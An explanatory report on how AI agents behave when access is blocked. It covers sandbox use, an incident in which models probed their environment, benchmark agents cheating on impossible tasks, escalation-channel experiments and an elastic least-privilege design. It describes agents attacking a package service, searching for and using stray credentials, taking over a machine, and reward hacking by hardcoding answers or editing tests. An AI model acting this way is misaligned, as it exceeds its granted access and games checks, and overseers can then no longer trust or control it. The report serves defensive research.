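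A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Some of these may have run inside a container, where switching off the prompts is sensible, but Anthropic doesn't count those sessions separately. The growth in broad rules is harder to excuse. The share of users with a rule for shell commands was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Designers should consider whether developers will keep a sandbox turned on, as well as how strict its rules are. A sandbox that blocks every package registry gives no protection if developers turn it off. A slightly looser one that allows a read-only package mirror may protect more, provided the mirror can't relay requests to other sites.

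### Blocked tasks and probing

Refusing access can also change what an agent tries next. OpenAI found that the models involved in the July incident had increasingly learned during training to probe and exploit their environment, especially when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. Training sometimes rewarded this, for example when an agent took over its machine to change the time of a post.

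The benchmark tasks show a similar pattern. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board, and the other 700 made up 7%. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (93/198 divided by 7/700).

METR's investigation supports this reading. METR notes that the benchmark's creators consider about 30% to 40% of the targets impossible to exploit in the intended way. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task.

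This is good evidence that agents without a legitimate way to succeed will look for another way, but much weaker evidence that strict confinement causes the behavior. Many ExploitGym tasks were impossible because of the target program, so internet access would not have provided the intended solution. Agents also work longer on hard tasks, and agents that worked longer joined the message board more often, so the effects of difficulty and working time are hard to separate in these figures.

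In May, the agent with the spreadsheet task attacked the package service because network restrictions blocked its access to files it needed. But web access did not keep another agent from using an exposed Hugging Face token on May 13, after it had searched the web without success.

Ordinary coding agents react to blocked access in much the same way. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and searched environment variables and configuration files for other keys. The PocketOS agent also found its token after a credential problem.

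An agent is likely to start searching for other credentials when it hits a login error. An operator who narrows the token for a task but leaves stronger keys in the same environment may therefore make the agent more likely to find them. Removing those keys before narrowing the token is safer.

### A way to report a blocked task

If blocked tasks lead to probing, a stuck agent needs an acceptable alternative. The agents in July had no obvious way to report a problem. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a person or another outside party about the hacking, and none of those agents told anyone. Some saw no easy way to do so, but METR also found that they did not look for one, so they might not have used a reporting channel even if they had one.

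In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested whether agents would use an escalation channel. Gomez gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty automatic tests, some of which rejected correct solutions. The models could reward hack (get a good score without doing the task as intended) by hardcoding the expected answers or editing the tests.

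Gomez varied whether the agents had a tool for reporting a defect to an independent authority, and whether they had a written policy prohibiting cheating. A separate condition only added a brief instruction to the prompt. Each condition had 360 runs, with each model attempting each problem five times.

| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither the tool nor the policy | 23.6% |
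| Brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

The agents did not seem to use defect reports as an excuse to give up. They solved 52.5% of the problems with both measures and 50.6% with neither, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rarely reported a defect and cheated in the same run.

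The written policy reduced cheating more than the reporting tool alone, but the study supports offering both. With both, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, and all the remaining cheating came from two Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with either measure alone than with neither.

Nine problems are too few to show how well this works in general, and Gomez left out six models because they had cheated too rarely in an initial test. The problems were also solvable, unlike many in ExploitGym, and an agent that has spent two days on an impossible task may behave differently. Still, Anthropic saw a similar effect after telling its research model it could end an impossible task without penalty, and a reporting tool gives the agent no additional access to misuse.

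The agent must also have a reason to use the tool. If a test scores a justified report as a failure, an agent trained to score well has reason to keep trying. Gomez notes that OpenAI identified "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of the patterns behind the July incident. OpenAI has proposed rewarding models during training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. Someone also has to read the reports and either repair the tasks or grant the missing access where it is justified.

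### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose that agents see what each permission costs while they plan. Their example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub. A traditional GitHub token with broad access gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and they work in every repository the user can access. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. But the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, so a token that suits the first task is too narrow for the second.

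Under elastic least privilege, the agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. It can request more, up to a limit its owner sets in advance, and each addition expires after a set time. Holding extra permissions uses up a budget that slowly refills. The agent can save budget by choosing a less powerful tool or giving up access early. If the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline and the owner receives one combined request instead of many separate prompts.

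More powerful permissions cost more. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. A multiplier raises the cost as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. For example, an organization might forbid an agent to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to communicate outside or change things. If φ is the fraction of the combination already present, the multiplier is:

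```
s = 1 / (1 - φ)
```

With one of the three properties, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, the multiplier is 3. With all three, it would be infinite, and the system refuses the request. A property still counts after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it, because the agent may retain what it read.

Agents currently seem to do little to limit their own access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Showing agents a price might help, but they have no inherent reason to save their budget, so their training or instructions would have to provide one. The hard limits do not depend on the agent trying to save, because a separate service issues the credentials and enforces the budget.

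Parkinson and colleagues report no experiments and say that how well the approach works is an open question. Their threat model also excludes credentials missing from the operator's description of the system, so it leaves out most credentials an agent might find. An agent that finds a key in a stray file can use it without drawing on its budget, so deducting authorized access from that budget might even make the found key more attractive. Running out of budget can also block another of the agent's tasks, and the agent would need a way to report that.
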